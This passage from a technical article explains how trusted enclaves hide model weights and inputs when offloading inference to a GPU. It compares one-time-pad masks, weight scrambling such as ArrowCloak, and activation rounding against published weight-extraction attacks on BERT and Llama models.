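The enclave computes Wr beforehand, so it can subtract Wr and keep Wx. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, as in the lattice problems described earlier, so the GPU receives only remainders.

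The small layer from the earlier examples has the weights 2, −1, 0.6 and 3, and turns the input (3, 2) into (4, 7.8). The enclave multiplies the weights by 10 to get the whole numbers 20, −10, 6 and 30, so the scaled output is (40, 78). With p = 211, the steps are as follows.

1. Before the input arrives, the enclave draws the mask r = (150, 210). It computes 20 × 150 − 10 × 210 = 900, which leaves a remainder of 56, and 6 × 150 + 30 × 210 = 7,200, which leaves 26.
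2. When the input (3, 2) arrives, the enclave adds the mask to get (153, 212) and sends the remainders, (153, 1).
3. The GPU computes 20 × 153 − 10 × 1 = 3,050 and 6 × 153 + 30 × 1 = 948, and returns the remainders, (96, 104).
4. The enclave subtracts (56, 26) to get (40, 78) and divides by 10. The result is (4, 7.8), the exact output.

The GPU's owner sees 153 in place of the first input. Each possible input has exactly one mask that gives 153, and the enclave was equally likely to draw any of them, so the owner learns nothing about the input. Cryptographers call such a mask a one-time pad, and the enclave must never use it twice. If the same mask covered a 3 and later an 8, the owner would see 153 and 158 and know that the inputs differ by 5.

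A mask drawn from the ordinary real numbers can't hide a value this well. Nobody can draw a number uniformly from an unlimited range, and a bell-curve mask still makes some inputs likelier than others. A very large mask also destroys the precision of the value it covers. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 binary digits, so a mask a million times larger than the activation leaves about four of them for the activation.

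The product W(x + r) splits into Wx + Wr only because the layer is linear. The enclave therefore has to apply the non-linear functions itself, which in VGG16 account for about 1.5% of the computation. Attention multiplies two activations, and if both are masked, the product contains terms that mix one activation with the other's mask. The enclave can't compute these terms in advance. TransLinkGuard, a 2024 system for language models, gives the GPU the queries, keys and values unmasked.

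### How a mask on activations protects weights

In *Slalom*, the GPU's owner already has the weights, and the mask protects only the user's input. Systems that protect weights use masks to limit what the attacker can observe. Refael and colleagues proposed splitting the computation between a device and a server. The device works on a masked activation and the server subtracts the mask's effect, so the device never sees a layer's complete input and output.

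TransLinkGuard stores the weights on the GPU in a secretly shuffled order, and the enclave has to put some activations into the matching order. The GPU already holds those activations unshuffled, so its owner could compare the two versions and recover the secret order. The enclave adds a mask before shuffling to prevent this.

A fresh one-time pad acts like noise with an infinite distortion ratio r against a regression attacker, while the honest user's only distortion is the tiny r from fixed-point rounding. The enclave never removes keyed noise, so that noise must be small enough for the GPU's computation to remain usable.

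### Rounding for the sake of the mask

A masking system rounds because modular arithmetic needs whole numbers, and it can round as finely as the prime allows, whereas a defender who rounds activations to slow an attacker wants a large rounding error. Tramèr and Boneh multiply every input and weight by 2⁸ and round, which keeps eight binary places. For an activation with a variance of one, the distortion ratio is about 0.0000013, which is 1/64 of the ratio for an ordinary 8-bit quantizer that covers four standard deviations on each side of the mean. Accuracy fell by less than 0.5% in the image classifiers they tested, which were versions of VGG16, MobileNet and ResNet.

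The prime also has to be more than twice the magnitude of every scaled output, or results wrap around. In the small example, an output of 11 would become 110, then 110 − 211 = −101, and the enclave would read it as −10.1. *Slalom* uses p = 2²⁴ − 3, because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic on a GPU is exact only for whole numbers up to 2²⁴. Outputs carry a factor of 2¹⁶ (2⁸ from the input and 2⁸ from the weight), so they must lie between about −128 and 128. This range is too narrow for language models, whose largest activations can exceed 1,000.

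Saini and colleagues used a larger prime, 2³¹ − 1, for Llama-3-8B, which would allow outputs up to about 16,000 with the same eight digits. They report that the model scored 82.34% on the GSM8K maths problems both with and without shielding. Crude 4-bit rounding had made other models useless on the same benchmark.

### The work of computing the mask's effect

The enclave needs Wr for each new mask, and computing it takes as many multiplications as computing Wx, so sending the layer to the GPU saves nothing if the enclave computes Wr while the user waits. Tramèr and Boneh have the enclave compute Wr for many masks during idle periods. It encrypts the results, stores them on ordinary disk and uses each one once. It doesn't need to store the masks, because a cryptographic generator recreates them from a short secret seed. With Wr precomputed, private inference with checks on the GPU's answers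 ran 4 to 11 times as fast as running the whole network in the enclave.

Measurements by Saini and colleagues show how quickly a language model would use up such a stock. In Llama-3-8B, the last matrix of each feed-forward block has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, and their enclave took more than 70 milliseconds to compute the effect of one mask. Across 32 layers, that is over two seconds per token. An enclave that prepared masks all day would have enough for about 39,000 tokens, which a device generating 20 tokens a second would use in 32 minutes. Their code ran on a single processor thread, so a better implementation could prepare more. The effects for 39,000 tokens would take up about 20 gigabytes. That stock would be enough for someone who asks a few questions a day, but not for a device that generates text continuously.

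When the enclave computed the masks' effects on demand, the first token after a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds. Reusing a small set of precomputed masks cut this to 3.61 seconds. With eight prompts at a time, reuse raised throughput from 0.5 to 18.6 tokens a second.

### Reusing a few masks

At startup, the enclave prepares a small set of random vectors, typically ten, and their effects. For each activation, it draws a random coefficient for each vector and uses these coefficients to compute a weighted sum of the vectors and the matching weighted sum of their effects. This reduces memory from about 224 MB to 0.7 MB per layer, and time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

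Each mask is a different mixture of the same ten vectors, so it can shift an activation of 14,336 numbers in only ten directions. The rest of the activation has no protection when it leaves the enclave. An attacker can learn these directions from the traffic and then ignore them.

Saini and colleagues used this flaw in the six-minute attack on a Llama-3-8B layer that they published in February 2026. A layer in a 405-billion-parameter model took about 101 minutes. The attack required as many masks as there were vectors in the set, and it always worked once that number was reached. Mixing a random subset of the vectors each time only increased the number of observations needed. The attack time grew in proportion to the size of the set, but a 128 MB enclave has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer.

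The attacker obtained an exact copy, which scored the same 82.34% on GSM8K and ran at the unprotected model's 240 tokens a second instead of the shielded system's 18. The experiments simulated TransLinkGuard's protocol with a reused set of masks and let the attacker send chosen vectors into the enclave. They show that reusing masks breaks this kind of protocol, but they didn't test a commercial product. A related attack defeated the integrity checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP. These checks hide test inputs with known outputs among the data and, like the masks, build them from a small fixed set.

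### Cheap masks on the weights

A designer can also mask the weights themselves, so that the GPU multiplies by W + R instead of W and the enclave subtracts the effect of R. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fully random R would hide the weights well but make the enclave do as much work as the GPU. Published systems therefore use changes with a simple structure, which Zhou and colleagues reduce to four types. They timed the enclave's correction for a 768 × 768 matrix and 768 tokens. Here, a row of W holds the weights for one output.

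| Change to the weights | Enclave's correction (ms) | What the GPU's owner can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Add random numbers to a few entries | 7.4 | All the other entries |
| Add a table that varies in only one to four directions | 3.1 to 9.5 | Everything outside those directions |
| Multiply each row by a secret number | 0.9 | The direction of each row |
| Shuffle the rows | 4.1 | The rows, in the wrong order |

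The GPU took about 0.25 milliseconds for the multiplication, so even these lightweight corrections took longer than the multiplication they protected. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave, which probably exaggerates the difference.

The leftover information is useful because most makers start from a public model. Suppose fine-tuning turns the public row (0.61, 2.95) into (0.6, 3), and the enclave multiplies the result by 5 and releases (3, 15) in a shuffled position. The second number is still five times the first, close to the ratio of 4.8 in the public row, while the two numbers in the layer's other row, (2, −1), have opposite signs. The owner can therefore tell which public row the released one came from. With hundreds of numbers per row, the match is much clearer.

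In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues published an attack that works on any combination of the four changes. They tested it against six versions of the protection, using text classifiers from two model families (BERT and Qwen2.5) and an image classifier. The attacker had the public model and labelled data equal to at most 1% of the training set. The attacker's surrogate models averaged between 90.0% and 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the unscrambled weights and 62.5% for one with only the public model and the same data.

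Changing the secret keys frequently can help this attacker, because each new weight mask covers the same weights, whereas each new one-time pad covers a new activation. Each structured mask exposes different information about the weights, and the attack combines several masked versions of one matrix to remove the masks.

Zhou and colleagues' replacement also mixes the rows with one another and the columns with one another. The same attack averaged 62.2% against it, about the same as the public model alone. They did not adapt the attack to the new scheme, and the individual results support their caution. On one language task, the surrogate reached only 35.9%, while an attacker who ignored the scrambled weights would have reached 45.8%, so the attack used the available information poorly. On a sentiment task with the smaller Qwen model, the surrogate still reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2%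 for the public model.

### ArrowCloak

Scaling and shuffling leave the direction of each row visible. To hide these directions, ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each row, which changes every direction with little overhead. But because every row contains the same added direction, the owner can detect it by examining the whole matrix at once.

In August 2026, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* described an attack that finds this direction, removes it and matches the rows to the public model. The attack needs no queries or training data, and took 11.5 seconds on a BERT model. Across six pairs of model and task, it matched 99.92% to 100% of the rows correctly. Copies of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs.

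ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors, the lattice problem described earlier. That claim requires a proof that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve the lattice problem, but the designers only rewrote their own equation to look like that problem. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* also notes that the lattice problem requires random public numbers and independent errors, whereas ArrowCloak derives both from the same weights. It cites a 2018 result by Bootle and colleagues that least squares solves the problem efficiently under mild conditions when there is no modulus.

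Adding more secret directions weakens the attack but moves work back into the enclave. The table gives results for BERT on a two-way sentiment task, where random guessing would agree with the original model about half the time.

| Secret directions | Enclave's correction work, as a share of running the layers there | Copy's agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 95.5% |
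| 128 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 48.1% |

When the copy finally becomes useless, the correction takes as much arithmetic as running the protected layers inside the enclave.

### Paying in accuracy or in enclave time

A defender who uses fresh masks keeps the model's accuracy and doesn't need to estimate how many observations the attacker will collect. The drawback is that the enclave takes part in every masked layer. In *Slalom*, the enclave and GPU exchanged more than 50 MB for each image that VGG16 classified. In the prototype of Zhou and colleagues, one BERT block protected by ArrowCloak took 923 milliseconds, of which the GPU's arithmetic took 6.

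Distortion adds almost no work for the enclave. After one crossing, the GPU can run all the remaining layers at full speed, including the non-linear functions. A mask can't replace distortion in that design, because the GPU needs usable values. With a mask, the enclave would have to keep unmasking, applying non-linear functions and masking again until it reached a value that could be released. The GPU's speed makes distortion attractive on a device that generates text all day, but every user gets less accurate output, and the defender has to assume that the attacker's copy improves with each observation.

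Distortion fails gradually if the defender underestimates how long an attacker will persist, and for a linear layer the regression formula predicts how good the copy will be after a given time. Fresh masks reveal nothing to the attacker, but a small shortcut in generating them, such as reusing them, can expose a whole layer within minutes. Testing only whether the shielded model still answers correctly won't detect the flaw, since the model with reused masks scored exactly as well as the original.

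A maker who can retrain the model has another way to reduce the enclave's work. *TEESlice* starts from a public network, leaves it unchanged on the GPU and trains small private segments that fit in the enclave. In its evaluation, this caused no discernible loss of accuracy and took a tenth of the computation of other partition designs at the same level of security. The private weights never leave the enclave, but the GPU still needs activations that those weights have influenced. If the enclave released these activations unmasked, the owner could fit the segments by regression, and smaller segments take fewer observations to fit.

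## Whether any setting protects the weights at acceptable accuracy

For a single shielded linear layer, no level of rounding or noise protects the weights for long while leaving the network useful. The argument has three premises:

1. The layers after the partition boundary compute with the distorted activations, so the distortion has to be small enough for them to tolerate.
2. Every observation depends on the same hidden weights, so an attacker can pool thousands of observations. The later layers get one distorted copy of each activation and have nothing to pool.
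3. Observations cost the device's owner almost nothing.

The owner can therefore average away any distortion that the network tolerates. The copy becomes more accurate than the released activations after the same number of observations at any noise level, so greater tolerance only increases the time an attacker needs to make a copy of a given quality. Each premise has exceptions, some of which usefully delay an attacker.

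### Observations needed at each precision

Suppose the attacker wants a copy whose squared error is 0.0001 of the output's variance, about as fine as 8-bit rounding. The table applies the regression formula to a layer with 4,096 inputs and a quantizer with a range of four standard deviations on either side. The last three columns give accuracy in percent at the same number of bits. Sung and colleagues measured the first two at a single split, and Yang and colleagues measured the third with two boundaries while testing their RAC compression system.

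| Bits | Observations | Time at 20 tokens a second | ResNet50, images | Llama-2-13B, seven benchmarks | Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 4,096 | 3 minutes | – | 63.6 | 91.9 |
| 8 | 7,400 | 6 minutes | 74.5 | 63.5 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 57,000 | 48 minutes | 74.5 | 62.6 | – |
| 4 | 857,000 | 12 hours | 74.2 | 57.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 13.7 million | 8 days | 68.1 | 47.9 | – |

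Removing a bit quadruples the distortion, but the number of observations an attacker needs quadruples only below about 6 bits. Going from 8 bits to 6 multiplies that number by about 8 instead of 16, because the attacker needs at least roughly 4,100 observations at any precision.

The accuracy columns match the rest of the table only loosely, because both groups set the quantizer's range by the largest values, so their steps were probably wider than the formula assumes. The 70B model's score at 8 bits also depends on how strictly the test matches answers. The table uses the looser rule, and under a stricter one the score rose from 73.8% to 85.2%. Quantization probably did reduce the model's accuracy, given its large loss on MATH-500.

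Many attackers would accept a worse copy, since some language models still work fairly well with a distortion ratio of 0.04. To get a copy with a ratio of 0.01, the attacker needs about 12,600 observations at 4 bits, which takes 11 minutes, and 141,000 at 2 bits, which takes two hours.

### Where rounding stops behaving like noise

The formula treats rounding errors as random noise, which works for normally distributed outputs down to about 3 bits. At 2 bits, plain least squares gets the scale slightly wrong, which keeps the copy's squared error at about 0.00019 of the output's variance, so the copy never reaches the target in the table. An attacker who corrects the scale reaches the target after about 13.4 million observations. The best estimate, which uses the interval around each rounded value, needs only about 450,000 observations, or six hours. Its error is proportional to the rounding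 step, so each bit removed only doubles the number of observations it needs.

Outliers break the noise model at higher precision. In the made-up vector with one value of 127.3, a 4-bit quantizer with enough range for that value rounds about 97% of the ordinary values to zero. If a shielded linear layer produced this vector, least squares would converge to about 31% of each weight behind an ordinary output. After correcting the scale, the attacker would have an effective distortion ratio of 4.5 instead of 0.02. Least squares would then need about 186 million observations, or three and a half months, to reach the target, though it could produce a copy with a ratio of 0.01 in about one day. The best estimate would reach the target in roughly two days.

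A quantizer like this makes the network useless long before it stops an attacker from extracting the weights. The 1.9% score in the table came from a single 4-bit scale of this kind. An owner who ran a regression for a day would still get a good copy of the layer.

Image classifiers tolerate much coarser rounding. In *Lightweight Compression of Intermediate Neural Network Features for Collaborative Intelligence*, Cohen, Choi and Bajić (2021) compressed the activations at the network's split point to an average of 0.6 to 0.8 bits each, with less than a 1% loss of accuracy and no retraining. Lossless coding after rounding gives common values shorter codes, so this average understates the number of rounding levels.

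Accuracy depended heavily on the clipping range. Rounding to 3 bits without clipping cut ResNet50's accuracy from 75.8% to 59.7%, and clipping first recovered most or all of the loss. At 1 bit, Cohen and colleagues got the best accuracy by clipping at about 7, although clipping at about 5 gave the smallest quantization error. At 2 bits and below, the distortion ratio is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, as well as to the attacker's effort.

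But convolutional classifiers are also the easiest networks to copy, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position in the image, so one picture gives an attacker many observations. The part of ResNet50 that Cohen and colleagues split has 28 × 28 = 784 positions, and the last convolution of each block has only 128 inputs. By the regression formula, an attacker who sees 2-bit outputs from that convolution needs about 427,000 observations to reach the target in the table. That takes about 540 pictures, or 18 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so a real attacker would need more pictures, but several times as many would still take only minutes.

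### Distortion that the later layers can ignore

Later layers hardly respond to errors in some directions, so a defender can add heavy noise there with little loss of accuracy. The attacker then needs many more observations to estimate the weights that produce those directions, but can still build a working copy because the later layers hardly respond to the copy's errors there either. In the directions that do matter, the activations leave the enclave with little noise. If the noise is drawn fresh for each observation, the copy's errors lie in the same directions as the noise and shrink as the attacker collects more observations. A network that works with the released activations will therefore also work with the copy.

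If the enclave removes the noise before inference continues, as in *SpliTEE*, the noise is a mask, which takes enclave time but doesn't reduce accuracy. A design between distortion and masking keeps a clean activation h in the enclave, sends h + e to the GPU, and adds the returned f(h + e) to h. The error in the next activation is then f(h + e) − f(h), without the e that a residual connection would otherwise carry forward. If the block f changes by at most half as much as its input, the error's variance is at most a quarter of the noise variance. The defender can then use roughly four times the noise variance for the same accuracy, which quadruples the observations needed for a copy of a given quality. This is equivalent to about one bit in the table. However, the enclave has to take part in every block, and a defender who accepts that could use a fresh mask instead and leak nothing.

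### Blocks that no single matrix describes

If the enclave holds several layers with non-linear functions between them, the attacker can still pool observations but must train a network on them. Researchers have done this with clean activations. For example, *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) describes an attack in which a server trains an imitation of a client's layers without knowing their structure.

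In *UnSplit* (2021), the attacker knew neither the client's inputs nor its weights, and estimated both together. Averaged over the three earliest split points, the copies scored 95.6% on handwritten digits, 83.9% on pictures of clothing and 55.7% on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10. The owner of a partitioned device has an easier problem, since the GPU's memory holds the inputs. But the CIFAR-10 result suggests that a non-linear block can partly protect its weights even without distortion.

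Distortion adds to this protection by increasing the data the attacker needs. Suppose the enclave holds ten consecutive layers of the size used in Llama-3-8B, about 2.2 billion weights, and releases only the last activation. The estimate used for distillation implies that a surrogate would match the released activations after roughly half a million to a million observations, or less than a day. With 4-bit rounding, reaching a squared error of 0.0001 would take about 111 million observations, or two months, while reaching 0.01 would take about a day. These figures assume that training finds the best fit, which becomes less likely as the block gets deeper.

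Two months might satisfy some makers, but the enclave would be running 10 of the model's 32 layers. If the enclave is 50 times slower than the GPU, the whole model runs about 16 times slower than on the GPU alone. Most of the protection in this design comes from the enclave's size, and a larger enclave makes the model slower.

### Preventing the attacker from pooling

A defender could also try to make observations from different times incompatible. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a way for many participants to train and run a network together without any of them obtaining all the weights. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers. At intervals, neighbouring participants multiply their weights by a random matrix and its inverse. These cancel in the network's output, but weights collected at different times no longer fit together. Changing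 the matrix every 30 seconds slowed inference by 3%, and 10,000 changes left the accuracy of two small language models essentially the same.

An enclave could transform its activations in the same way. If it changed the transformation every 30 seconds while generating 20 tokens a second, it would release only 600 observations between changes, too few to solve for 4,096 unknowns. But the weights on the GPU would have to change to match each new transformation, and the GPU's owner can read them.

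Suppose the activation is a single number and the next weight on the GPU is 3. The GPU's weight becomes 1.5 if the enclave doubles the activation, and 0.6 if the enclave later multiplies it by 5 instead. The ratio of these weights is 2.5, so the owner can multiply the earlier observations by 2.5 and pool them with the later ones. The same calculation works with matrices, as long as the GPU's weights respond to every direction of the activation. The scheme of Long and colleagues is less vulnerable to this because each participant controls only a small share of the machines and rarely holds neighbouring layers at the same time.

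### Limits on use, and delay

The figure of 20 observations a second is a low estimate, because a language model generates its answer one token at a time but processes a prompt's tokens in parallel. An owner who feeds in long documents can therefore collect observations as fast as the enclave can compute them.

The enclave could count tokens and stop at a daily limit. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words of prompts and answers combined, least squares would take 86 days at 4 bits and 3.7 years at 2 bits to reach the table's target. The best estimate would take 11 days at 4 bits and 45 days at 2 bits. To make a copy with a squared error of 0.01, least squares would need little more than a day at 4 bits and two weeks at 2 bits. This limit might suit an assistant that answers a few questions a day, but a program that reads long documents would use it up quickly. If the owners of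 100 devices shared their observations, all these times would be divided by 100.

The delay needed depends on how long the model keeps its value. If the maker replaces it every three months and sets no limit on use, an attacker can collect about 156 million observations before it is replaced. Keeping the squared error of a least-squares copy above 0.0001 after that many observations requires noise with 3.8 times the variance of the activations. No measured language model works with anywhere near that much noise.

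Long and colleagues measure protection by dividing the resources needed to make an equivalent copy by those needed to train the original. In their tests, repairing a network assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. If a model was trained on a trillion tokens, an attacker who fits a linear layer through a 4-bit boundary needs less than a millionth as many.

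The ratio is much higher when the maker's secret is a small change to a public model, provided the change is not low-rank. Estimating a random 1% change through noise takes 16 million observations, which may be more tokens than the maker used for fine-tuning.

### Exact weights and working copies

Distortion is better at preventing exact recovery. Suppose the enclave stores its weights in the 16-bit BF16 format and releases 4-bit activations. Least squares needs about 85 million observations, or seven weeks, before it can round a weight of typical size to the right stored value at least 95% of the time. Many smaller weights would still be wrong. The same attacker would have the copy in the table after 12 hours. The best estimator would recover the typical weights in about 16 hours, so a defender can count on the seven weeks only if the attacker uses least squares.

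A test that counts only exact recoveries can make a weak defence look strong. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) gives an example from a related problem, recovering a user's text from the values that cross a split in GPT-2. A defence called secret mixup cut the share of documents that attackers recovered whole to at most 1.48%, but they still recovered 83–91% of individual tokens. Adding noise to the training gradients at the split, or rounding them, left token recovery at 96.4–97.3%, against 97.4% with no defence. The experimenters did not adapt their attacks to each defence, so these results may still overstate the protection.

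### No study has measured both curves at a boundary

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to plot both users' accuracy and the quality of the stolen weights against distortion for a full-sized network at a real enclave boundary. The table above therefore combines a formula with accuracy measurements that others made for different purposes.

*Model Rake* comes closest to answering this. It reports the accuracy of both the defended model and the attacker's surrogate under noise, but only at one tuned noise level for each task, and the activations it protects pass between companies that train a model together. Noman and colleagues measured both the users' error and the attack's success at a range of precisions, but they rounded only the single final output of networks with at most about 3,300 weights. Shi and Fu rounded the outputs of a block in a real language model and measured how well their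 attack copied the block, but did not measure how the rounding affected the model's answers.

*Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks* (2021) measured both accuracy and resistance to attack when random noise was added to the activations of a split image classifier after training. Noise with a scale of about 0.5 prevented the attacker from reconstructing the input images, at a reasonable loss of accuracy. The same result is unlikely to hold for weights, because they influence every activation and an attacker can combine many noisy activations to estimate them. Each private image passes through the boundary only once, which leaves the attacker a single noisy activation to work from. A noise level that protects a user's data reasonably well may therefore only slightly delay the extraction of a layer's weights.

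### Distortion as one protection among several

Distorting activations takes very little computation. Rounding 4,096 outputs takes about 4,096 operations, whereas computing them from 4,096 inputs takes 16.8 million multiplications. Sung and colleagues rounded and compressed a language model's activations in about 0.7 milliseconds on a GPU, though an enclave would be slower. Zhou and colleagues require a protection for offloaded weights to give exactly correct results, add little work to the enclave and resist an attacker with a fixed budget of observations and labelled data. Distortion does not give exact results, but it adds less work to the enclave than any mask does.

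Rounding can also defeat attacks that weren't designed for it, as very fine rounding did to the 2020 cryptanalytic attack. If the outputs have a variance of one, an ordinary 6-bit quantizer has a step of 0.125, which is the coarsest setting Noman and colleagues tested. Their adapted attack also failed on every network at that setting. The accuracy losses at 6 bits in the table are small, so 6-bit rounding is a reasonable addition for an enclave that holds a non-linear block, if the maker has checked its effect on long answers. The evidence that rounding stops cryptanalytic attacks comes from toy networks, and it would do little against distillation.

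Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an earlier survey of privacy on edge devices that rates perturbation low in overhead and security, rates encryption high in both, and recommends combining them. To protect weights, perturbation is most usefully combined with a deeper shielded block, a limit on tokens and different fixed changes to the weights on each device, since these reduce what an attacker can learn or pool. Keeping the activations inside trusted hardware removes the need to distort them. *TZ-LLM* does this on a phone, although its threat model excludes physical attacks on memory because Arm's TrustZone does not encrypt memory.

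Adding distortion to another protection can sometimes help the attacker. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a combination of two exact weight-scrambling methods is no easier to break than either one alone. Similarly, fresh noise on a layer's output does not make that layer's weights easier to extract, because an attacker who had the clean output could add the noise themselves. But if the next shielded layer reads the noisy values, the noise can make that next layer's weights easier to estimate. A maker who shields several layers therefore has to test the combined design by attacking each one.
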